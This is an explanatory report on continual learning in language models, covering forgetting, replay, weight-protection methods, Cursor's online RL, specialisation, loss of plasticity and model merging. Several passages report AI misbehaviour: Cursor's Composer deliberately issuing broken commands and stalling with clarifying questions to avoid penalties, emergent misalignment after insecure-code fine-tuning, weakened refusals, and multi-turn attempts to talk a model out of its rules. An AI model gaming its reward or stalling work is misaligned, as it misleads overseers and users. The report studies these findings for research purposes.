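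The second input in task B is 0, so w₂ has no effect on the answer and its gradient is zero. Training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. With weights (3, 1), the model gets task B right, but on task A it now wrongly answers 3 + 1 = 4. The loss covered only task B, so it didn't include that error.

Weights of (3, −1) would get both tasks right. The developer can find them by mixing task A back into training, which researchers call replay. If each step moves a weight by half the current error times its input, a step on task B takes the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The model now answers 3 on task A, so a step on task A lowers both weights, to (1.5, 0.5). A second round, with one more step on each task, gives (1.875, 0.125). Each round covers a quarter of the remaining distance to (3, −1), and after ten rounds the weights are about (2.89, −0.89).

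Large networks forget for the same reason. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that training on a new task changes the weights that matter for an earlier one. According to *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, this can happen in any algorithm that updates shared weights on the current batch of data and ignores earlier batches.

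Pretraining mostly avoids forgetting because the developer shuffles the text, so every stretch of training mixes recipes, court rulings and computer code. Experience at work arrives one project at a time. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, measured the difference with 20 small tasks, each a set of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A network that saw the tasks one after another ended with an average accuracy of 53%, compared with 83% on shuffled data. With five passes through each task instead of one, accuracy rose to 89% on shuffled data but fell to 43% on ordered tasks, because the extra training made the forgetting worse.

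### The forgetting matrix

To measure forgetting, researchers test the system on every task after every stage of training and put the scores in a grid called a forgetting matrix. The one below uses invented numbers for an office assistant trained on sales summaries, then emails, then invoices.

| Accuracy (%) | Summaries | Emails | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 40 | 50 | 30 |
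| After summaries | 80 | 55 | 30 |
| After emails | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| After invoices | 60 | 85 | 75 |

Write R(i, j) for the score on task j after stage i, with row 0 for the system before any training and K for the number of tasks. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in earlier tasks between the moment the system finished training on them and the end:

BWT = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), for k = 1 to K − 1

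Summaries fell from 80 to 60 and emails from 90 to 85, so backward transfer is (−20 − 5) / 2 = −12.5 points. A large negative value is catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer (FWT) measures how much earlier stages helped with a task before the system had trained on it:

FWT = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), for k = 2 to K

Training on summaries raised the email score from 50 to 55, and by the end of the email stage the invoice score had risen from 30 to 40. Forward transfer is the average of these two gains, (5 + 10) / 2 = +7.5 points.

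Backward transfer is easy to misread on its own. A frozen model scores exactly zero because it neither forgets nor learns. The assistant in the table has clearly forgotten something, but its average over the three tasks still rose from 40 to about 73.

### Replay and protected weights

Replay needs a store of old examples, and the store has to grow with what the model knows. *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) reports results for networks that learned to recognise groups of images, one group after another. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of image, accuracy on the earlier groups fell by an average of 96 points after plain fine-tuning. Replay from a store of 500 old images cut that loss to 45 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more kinds, a store of the same size cut it only from 79 points to 75. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual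 Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay is increasingly difficult to get right for language models, because they have already been through several rounds of training.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use stored examples as a check on each training step. They compare the gradient for the new task, g, with the gradient for the stored examples of each old task, gₖ, and accept the step only if

g · gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task k

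If the product is negative, the step would raise the loss on an old task, so the method takes the closest step that wouldn't. In the two-weight model, this rule would take effect as soon as training on task B began to raise the loss on task A. It would then raise w₁ and lower w₂ by equal amounts, ending almost exactly at (3, −1). On the rotated digits, the method reached 86% with one pass per task. Its backward transfer was +0.05, so training on later tasks slightly improved performance on earlier ones.

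Kirkpatrick and colleagues avoid storing examples. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to task A and adds a penalty to the loss for task B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information and is large if a small change in weight i would make the model noticeably worse at task A. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

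This doesn't fix the two-weight model. Both weights matter equally to task A, so the penalty resists changes to both with the same strength. With λ = 1, training on task B ends at (2, 1), where the model answers 3 on task A and 2 on task B, both wrong. The penalty treats each weight separately, although task A needs only their sum to stay at 2.

If the model has spare weights, the penalty can let it learn task B without losing task A. Suppose the model has a third weight, w₃, which starts at 0 and whose input is 0 in task A and 1 in task B. Plain training would split the change between w₁ and w₃ and end at (2, 1, 1), which makes the answer to task A wrong. The penalty holds w₁ and w₂ in place but leaves w₃ free, so training ends at (1, 1, 2) and both answers are right. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect large networks to have this kind of room, because many different settings of the weights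 work equally well.

They tested the method on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. An agent with ordinary training never learned more than one game, and its total score stayed below 1 out of 10. An agent with the penalty learned several. The penalty helped less on Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated digits, where average accuracy after one pass through the data was 55%, compared with 53% for ordinary training.

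### Add-on weights and self-distillation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights that are added to them. For a layer with a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, LoRA might represent the change as the product of two grids, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, and so train 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Deleting the extra weights restores the original model exactly, but while they are active they affect every task, so the model can still forget. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models trained with LoRA forget less than fully fine-tuned ones but also learn less.

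In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes the original form of one such method, SDFT. The model first answers a question with a demonstration in its context, and training then adjusts its weights until it gives much the same answer without the demonstration. An AI shop assistant could learn to subtract returned goods this way, by imitating the drafts it writes when the manager's correction is in its context. This comes close to the step Karpathy said models lack, turning the day's context into lasting memory.

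Because the model wrote the training material itself, training on it should change the model little beyond adding the lesson, which probably limits forgetting. For the same reason, the model can't learn to do something this way if it fails even with the lesson in its context. For instance, worked examples didn't help the vision models count line crossings, so self-distillation from those examples wouldn't help either.

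### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues try to change only the weights that hold a particular fact. They replace one layer in the middle of a network with a memory layer, a table of a million slots of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer does four separate lookups and uses only the 32 best-matching slots from each.

Restricting training to the slots the model had just used still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

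score = (slot's share of this batch's lookups) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text, 1,000 in the main experiments, and n is how many of those batches use the slot. A slot that every batch uses gets a multiplier of log(1001/1001) = 0, so it scores zero however often the new fact uses it. A slot that only nine batches use gets log(1001/10), or about 4.6. The method trains the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the test with single facts, and freezes everything else.

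In that test, a model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. Lin and colleagues then tested it on Natural Questions, a different set of questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA, and 11% after sparse memory updates. With sparse memory updates, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as it did with the other two methods.

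The percentage drops look more dramatic than the changes in score. The ordinary model started with only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions, so an 89% drop took it from a poor score to almost zero. Lin and colleagues also used a simpler training procedure for their own method than for its rivals. They report that their method still forgot less when all the methods used the same procedure, and that the simpler procedure made the rivals forget less but also learn less.

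A larger limitation is that the model learned only facts, which a system can also look up in a document store. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and hope the same approach will eventually help agents become better programmers, where looking things up is less useful, but they haven't tested it. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to pretrained models and again reports quick learning with little forgetting on similar question sets.

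*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) goes further and redesigns the whole network. It compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. In a transformer, attention adapts to every token it reads, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. The paper proposes adding parts that update at speeds between these two. Fast parts pick up new material and soon lose it, slow parts change little and keep it, and the network can partly recover from the slow parts what the fast ones have lost. The design also includes a component that learns its own rule for updating itself.

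They claim "promising results" on tests including language modelling, learning new knowledge and continual learning, and say the approach could make effective continual learning possible. They call their designs proofs of concept.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Most of these remedies come from experiments with their own tasks and scoring, so they are hard to compare with each other or with notes. In July 2026, a team that included researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Capital Fund Management published *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, which tests eight methods on the same sequences of tasks. All of them start from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights.

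| Method | What it changes | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | the prompt | revises the prompt after reading records of attempts |
| ACE | a playbook of notes | adds, keeps or drops entries |
| SFT | all weights | copies correct answers (ordinary fine-tuning) |
| SDFT | all weights | learns new answers while staying close to its previous version |
| GRPO | all weights | tries each question several times and reinforces the better attempts |
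| SDPO | all weights | learns to prefer its better attempts to its worse ones |
| Cartridges | a small add-on | compresses material into a block that the model reads before each question |
| In-place TTT | some weights, temporarily | adjusts to each input, then resets |

The researchers adapted SDFT to use the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher. For the four methods that change all the weights, they trained on 500 examples per stage in a single pass, which is only about 16 training steps.

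The model practised in three new domains in turn, first using software tools, then answering finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA learned fast, improving by almost 40% on finance, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern but was a little steadier. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above where they started. SDPO also kept its gains in finance and biology. Cartridges and in-place TTT hardly learned the new tasks.

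The result for prompts depends partly on the design of the test. Each method carried a single prompt or playbook from stage to stage, whereas a real harness could keep one for finance and another for biology and load the right one. The graders also gave no marks for answers in the wrong format, and the three tasks used different formats. A prompt that had shifted towards the biology format could therefore lose marks on finance even if the model's knowledge of finance had not changed.

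The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected facts that had changed. They also tested 50 facts that had stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the third, because it wrote new facts straight into the prompt. But its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and SDFT's halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Among the methods that change weights, GRPO rewrote outdated facts best, averaging 1.6 points above the untrained model. Its score on the unchanged facts didn't fall as it learned.

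Many Wikipedia edits only change the formatting, so the researchers also ran a cleaned version with genuine updates and partial credit for nearly right answers. In this version, SDFT no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but neither it nor ordinary fine-tuning learned the new ones. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 on the last stage, and SDPO had started from 0.17. The cleaned version is the better evidence, and most of the differences between methods in it are small.

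The short training may explain why the model learned so few facts. Lin and colleagues used a whole batch of paraphrases for each fact, while here each batch covered 32 different facts and the model went through the set once.

In the slow-drift test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year of reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. SDFT's accuracy stayed at about 50% on past years but climbed to about 62% on future years. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both. GRPO got worse, probably because share prices are so noisy that it often reinforced wrong answers. GEPA and ACE also did worse on future years, and the advice GEPA wrote into its prompt was generic.

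The 62% is weak evidence. Each year's test had only 50 reports, and towards the end of the sequence only one future year was left. Someone flipping a coin would get at least 62% of 50 questions right about 6% of the time.

The last test examined how agents handle changes they make themselves, using chains of tasks in working copies of web apps. In Gmail, for example, the agent had to create a label, rename it and apply it to an email, so a mistake in one step could spoil the next. The researchers tried only two methods on this test. ACE, with the larger model Qwen-32B, raised the success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen-8B's success rate from zero to 40% on three-step chains and from zero to 6.7% on ten-step chains.

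Both gains are less like learning on the job than they appear. The fine-tuned model copied successful runs by larger models, so it learned from their experience rather than its own. ACE learned from 25 to 30 chains, with none held back for testing.

The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough for most kinds of change, and that different kinds need different ways of updating. The study supports the second claim better than the first. SDFT did well at adding skills and poorly at replacing facts, and GRPO did the reverse, so a system that learns at work may need to recognise which kind of change it is facing. They warn against reading the results as a ranking, since they used one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

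### Updating the weights during use

GRPO needs several attempts at the same situation, which a benchmark allows, but a live customer gives an agent only one. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works with a single attempt.

The agent handles a case, and a checker scores the result. The system puts the record into a replay buffer, which stores recent experience. A separate process repeatedly trains a LoRA add-on on random batches from the buffer and loads the updated add-on into the running model. The system discards each record after a fixed number of updates.

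Reusing records lets a model learn more from each case, but an old record shows what an earlier version of the model did, so learning from it becomes less reliable as the model changes. With one training method, Fallah and colleagues found that results improved as they kept records for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

The system was tested on resistance to manipulation. Qwen3-8B had to follow rules in its system prompt while another model tried, over several turns, to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved, so one round of fine-tuning in advance wouldn't have been enough. The test used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the results are averages over nine runs.

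| Method | Success on groups not yet seen (%) | Forgetting on earlier groups (points) | Final success on all groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Past examples in the context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The reinforcement learning methods PPO and REINFORCE++ learn from a score alone. SDPO also uses written feedback, which may explain much of its lead. Tablan and colleagues saw a similar difference with notes, where corrections helped more than feedback on only whether the outcome was right. Both papers cite the same original work for SDPO, but the Berkeley comparison describes it as learning from pairs of better and worse answers, so SDPO's results in the two papers may not be comparable.

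The first column is the best evidence of learning that carries over, because the model hadn't trained on those groups, whereas the final scores include scenarios it had practised on. The comparison with context is also limited, because Fallah and colleagues put past examples into the prompt and didn't test a carefully edited playbook such as ACE. They measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so they wouldn't have detected a decline in arithmetic, for example.

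### A product that trains on its users

Cursor, a code editor, already updates models from what its users do. The only published results are the company's own. Its feature Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the training with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

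0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. Training needs data from the current version of the model, so the company releases a new version, watches how users respond and trains again. This cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to someone trying to concentrate but doesn't show that it had become better at writing code.

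In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its model for longer programming jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for lost abilities. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These figures describe an older product, since Cursor has moved on to Composer 2.5 (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).

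Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Its developers had been discarding examples in which the model issued a broken command, so it learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it began asking users clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. The company noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward.

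Cursor's approach is close to the frequent fine-tuning that Kokotajlo forecast, with engineers designing the reward and checking each version before release. It is further from what Patel wants, because Composer learns from its users in general. Jackson and colleagues say they are still exploring versions for particular organisations. A programmer who corrects Composer on Monday gets a model on Tuesday that has changed slightly in response to all users' corrections.

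## Could a system that keeps learning become more uneven?

Learning on the job would even out a system's abilities only if the system practiced where it is weak. But its experience comes from the work people give it, and they will probably give it work it already does well. A firm whose assistant is good with spreadsheets and bad at reading floor plans will send it more spreadsheets. After a year, the assistant would be better with spreadsheets and about as bad at reading floor plans as when it started.

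Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways learning can harm a system. In "unbalanced specialisation", the system becomes good in one domain at the expense of others, and in "guardrail degradation", its safety training weakens as it learns. They also allow that progress on one skill could improve another that seems unrelated.

### Practice in a single area

Most of the evidence on specialisation comes from models that developers trained on a chosen subject before release. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 18 open models with the version it started from, using 16 tests of maths, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The models had practised known material, mostly maths and code, through reinforcement learning. On average, they gained 2.87 points in the areas they had practised and lost 3.19 points elsewhere.

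Individual models varied a lot around these averages. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their own areas, but eight got worse inside them too. Three models fell by 23 to 28 points outside their areas, and without those three the average change there would have been a gain of 1.3 points.

These models also differed in size and training method, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. The maths copy gained 3.1 points in maths and lost 1.8 elsewhere. Its programming improved, but its answers on the knowledge-heavy subjects got worse. When they started from Llama 3.2 3B instead, maths training raised the maths score by 6.5 points and the other scores by 1.4 on average, so that copy became both better overall and more uneven.

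Some newer results are more encouraging. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer responds to typed commands. The model's score on this task rose by 14.2 points, and its scores in three kinds of computer environment it hadn't practised in rose by 5.0 to 11.8 points. In *ROSS* (2026), maths training improved every programming and instruction-following score measured, while code training left maths scores roughly unchanged.

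These findings mostly fit together, because maths, programming and computer commands all involve exact steps, and Hu and colleagues also found that practice in maths helped with code and vice versa. But *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in one domain helped with easier tests in others and did little for harder ones. A system that learned mainly from coding work might therefore improve at a range of code-like tasks and fall further behind in law.

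Whether this makes a system more uneven depends on which skills it practises. Suppose an assistant scores 90 on programming and 60 on reading contracts. If a year of programming takes it to 95 and 58, the gap grows from 30 points to 37. If a year of contracts takes it to 88 and 80, the gap shrinks to 8. These studies show that gains are often narrow, but they don't show that specialising always widens the gaps, because none of them compared practice on a model's strong skills with practice on its weak ones.

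### Skills with slow or vague feedback

Toner's point that AI improves fastest where results are easy to check could also apply to learning at work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, and most of its own tasks were chosen partly because they are checkable. The skills that get the clearest feedback at work, such as programming, are therefore often those that models have already practised heavily.

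Suppose an assistant adds up invoices and writes payment reminders. If a total is wrong, a program can alert the assistant immediately. Reminders are harder to judge because a customer may pay late for reasons unrelated to the wording. If 55% of customers pay on time with one wording and 50% with another, the assistant would need to send about 1,600 reminders of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A small firm might take years to send that many.

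I found no study that followed a system after release and compared how fast it improved at skills that can be scored reliably and skills that can't. The nearest evidence is from the ACE playbook. Without the correct answers, the playbook helped on app tasks, where running the code exposed errors, but not on labelling financial reports, where nothing exposed them. These were different tasks, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

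Clear feedback doesn't guarantee useful learning either. An automatic check usually measures only part of what makes work good, as Cursor found when Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands. If a task is so hard that almost every attempt fails, even a perfect checker gives the system very little to learn from.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, because the network may still do its old tasks well. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024).

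The researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and made each task a choice between two categories, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 categories give about half a million pairs, so the researchers could keep giving the network new tasks of about the same difficulty, and a drop in its scores would mean that it was learning less well. The network scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th its scores were close to or below those of a linear network, a much simpler kind with no hidden layers.

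In another test, the network learned to recognise 100 categories of image, five more at a time. Dohare and colleagues kept the old categories in the training data, so that forgetting couldn't explain the result. They compared this network with one retrained from scratch at each stage. The continuing network was ahead at first, fell behind after 40 categories, and ended with 5% lower accuracy. A simulated ant-like robot did much worse. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although its surroundings hadn't changed.

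Many units in the failing networks had become almost inactive. The researchers addressed this with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of little-used units to random values during training. This kept the image networks learning and, combined with a small penalty on large weights, largely preserved the robot's ability to adapt. Loss of plasticity is therefore a fault of the standard training methods, and researchers may be able to fix it.

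The 2024 study didn't test large language models, because running so many experiments on them would have been too expensive. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then started again with the first. After each round, the researchers trained a temporary copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

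Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, though the effect was fairly small and larger models held out longer. The 5-million-weight model began to decline after the first round, and the 83-million-weight model after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the number of weights multiplies T by about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion tokens. Both figures are guesses beyond the range of the experiment, though they are consistent with an earlier study of models of those sizes.

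An assistant that trained on 10 million tokens of work a day would take almost 500 years to get through 1.8 trillion. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the same decline when they mixed the languages, as in ordinary pretraining, so a model may already have gone through part of the decline when its developer releases it. A developer that trained one model on the work of many thousands of assistants would also reach 1.8 trillion tokens much sooner.

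Loss of plasticity would probably make old gaps in a system's abilities harder to close. The system would stay good at skills it learned early but learn later ones less well. Both studies tested how well a network learned new material, but neither compared its abilities with each other.

### Side effects on behaviour

Training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also sometimes praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans when asked ordinary questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original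 model. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Copies trained on secure code didn't behave like this, and neither did copies trained on examples in which the user had asked for the same insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues think the effect depends on the intent that the examples suggest. An assistant learning from real work would come across careless code and bad advice, even though an employer wouldn't deliberately train it on sabotage. Other researchers have found the same effect with bad medical and financial advice. Most of these training sets were at least partly artificial, so it isn't clear how often ordinary human mistakes would have the same result.

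The effect also seems less general than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping earlier avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had studied training in a smaller model and doubted that stopping early would be enough. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended on minor features of the data, and that response length explained much of one apparent recovery.

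Stopping early is harder for a system that is supposed to keep learning. Its developer could keep each update short, but many short updates might add up to the same overtraining. Schreiber and Goldstein tested only single rounds of training.

Even training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning two models on school maths problems made them substantially less safe, though training on harmful material had a larger effect. *SafeTune* (2026) suggests that this happens because safety behaviour depends on a small part of the space of possible weight changes, which training on other tasks can overwrite.

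The effect of medical training on safety evidently varies widely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that one medical version of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 61.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original and 4.8% for another medical version. The first version, UltraMedical, shares its name with models that became safer in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). A single safety test can therefore be misleading.

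Keeping the weights fixed doesn't remove the risk. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent built on a frozen model saved strategies from its earlier work. Afterwards, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. An employer who tested only the agent's coding ability could easily miss this.

### Copies that drift apart

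Composer sends every user the same updated model. Patel's ideal assistant would instead learn one workplace in detail, so after a year the copy in a hospital and the copy in a law firm would be different systems. Two copies in similar hospitals might also become different. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that small differences in experience could grow over time, or that copies could settle into different stable patterns of behaviour. They say researchers still need to test both possibilities.

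In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a way to use these differences, an idea he credits to Beren Millidge, a co-author of the study on Vietnamese. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind". The central model would learn from all of them by distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of others. Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might not learn anything important that the others had missed.

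A developer could also try to combine the copies' weights directly. The simplest method, task arithmetic, takes the change in each copy's weights since release and adds the changes to the original:

merged weights = W₀ + λ Σ αᵢ (Wᵢ − W₀)

W₀ denotes the original weights, Wᵢ denotes the weights of copy i, and αᵢ and λ control how much each change counts. The two-weight model that showed how networks forget also shows why this can fail. Both copies start with weights (1, 1).

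The hospital's copy learns that the input (1, 1) should give 4, which takes its weights to (2, 2). The law firm's copy learns that (1, 0) should give 5, which takes its weights to (5, 1). Adding both changes to the original weights gives (6, 2), and the merged model answers 8 for the hospital's input and 6 for the law firm's. Adding the average of the changes instead gives (3.5, 1.5), and the answers are 5 and 3.5. Both merged models get both tasks wrong, although weights of (5, −1) would get both right. Training on the two tasks together would find those weights, but it requires the hospital and the law firm to share their data.

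Experiments on merging real models have had modest results. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) used six methods to merge different numbers of fine-tuned versions of four open models, with 12 publicly available versions of each. On 16 general tests, only task arithmetic reliably beat the original models, generally by less than 1%. These tests don't show how much of its own speciality each version would keep, but Hitit and colleagues cite earlier work in which merged models kept much of it.

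Merging also seems to get harder the longer the copies train separately. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image models trained for 2,048 steps were more accurate on their own tasks than models trained for 256 steps (90.0% against 88.4%). But with several merging methods, combining the 256-step models gave a model that was about 3% more accurate than combining the 2,048-step ones. Assistants that had spent years in different workplaces might therefore be hard to combine. *Learning Not To Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each specialist before merging so that its changes affect other tasks less, which improved language-model merging by up to 2.9% over the best existing methods.

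Distillation avoids adding up weights, but it can spread one copy's faults to the others. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. So a developer pooling lessons from thousands of workplaces might not be able to screen out a harmful trait by reading the data.

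Some lessons shouldn't be pooled. One shop subtracts returned goods before calculating its totals, and another may have a good reason to do it afterwards. Patel and Millidge's picture allows for this, because each agent would combine a shared core with knowledge of its own job.

### When specialising is the point

People specialise too, and a tax lawyer may have forgotten most of her school physics without doing her job any worse. Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* describes a similar argument by Yueyang Liu and colleagues that a system with limited memory and computing power should discard some of what it has learned. In their simulations, when old tasks never came back, an agent that stored 1,000 past examples did as well as one that stored a million. Under tighter computing limits, agents with larger memories became less able to learn.

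The comparison with people works best when someone else still has the lost skill. A law firm can ask an accountant for help, and a company that keeps the original model can send other work to it. The comparison works less well when nobody knows what the system has lost. People can usually guess what a tax lawyer will be bad at, but they wouldn't expect training on school maths to make an assistant less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

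Specialisation is a fault when the system loses an ability its job still requires, or when people keep using it for work it no longer does well. An assistant that only processes a hospital's invoices can lose its French without harming the hospital, but it still needs to recognise fraudulent emails and refuse to disclose patients' records. If the hospital later asks the same copy to write to French-speaking patients, the lost French becomes a problem.

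## What did training on each puzzle show in the ARC-AGI tests?

Lasting weight updates can cause forgetting, loss of plasticity and drifting copies. A system can avoid these problems by training on one task, answering it and then discarding the new weights. Researchers have studied this test-time training closely on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles that people find fairly easy and that AI systems failed for years. The experiments show how much updating the weights can help beyond providing examples in the context.

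### What an ARC puzzle asks

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in each pair. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the exact output.

Here is an invented puzzle on a very small grid. A slash marks the end of a row, 0 is an empty cell, and the other digits are colours.

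| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 5 0 | 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 5 |
| Pair B | 0 0 0 / 0 7 0 / 7 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 7 / 0 0 7 |
| Pair C | 0 3 0 / 3 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 0 / 8 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

Each coloured cell slides to the right edge, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 0 0 8 / 0 0 0. Real grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and the rules are harder. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) reproduces one puzzle in which the solver must shrink a large object and give it the colour of some scattered dots.

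Chollet designed the test around his definition of general intelligence, the ability to learn new skills efficiently, including skills nobody prepared the system for. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that a solver needs no language or facts about the world, only basic ideas such as objects, simple geometry and small numbers, which children usually have before the age of four.

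Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The average participant in a larger study scored 60.2% on the public puzzles, so calling them "easy for humans" is a slight overstatement. Early language models still did far worse, and GPT-4o scored 9%.

### Training on one puzzle, step by step

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on artificial puzzles. They then put the model through the following steps for each test puzzle.

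1. **Hold one pair out.** The model sees pairs A and B in full and the input of pair C, and has to produce C's output. Holding out each pair in turn gives three exercises with known answers.
2. **Make variants.** A program rotates, mirrors and recolours the grids and changes the order of the examples. If it turns the little puzzle above clockwise by a quarter, the cells slide down instead of right. The rule is now different, but it still holds for every pair, so the variant is a fair exercise.
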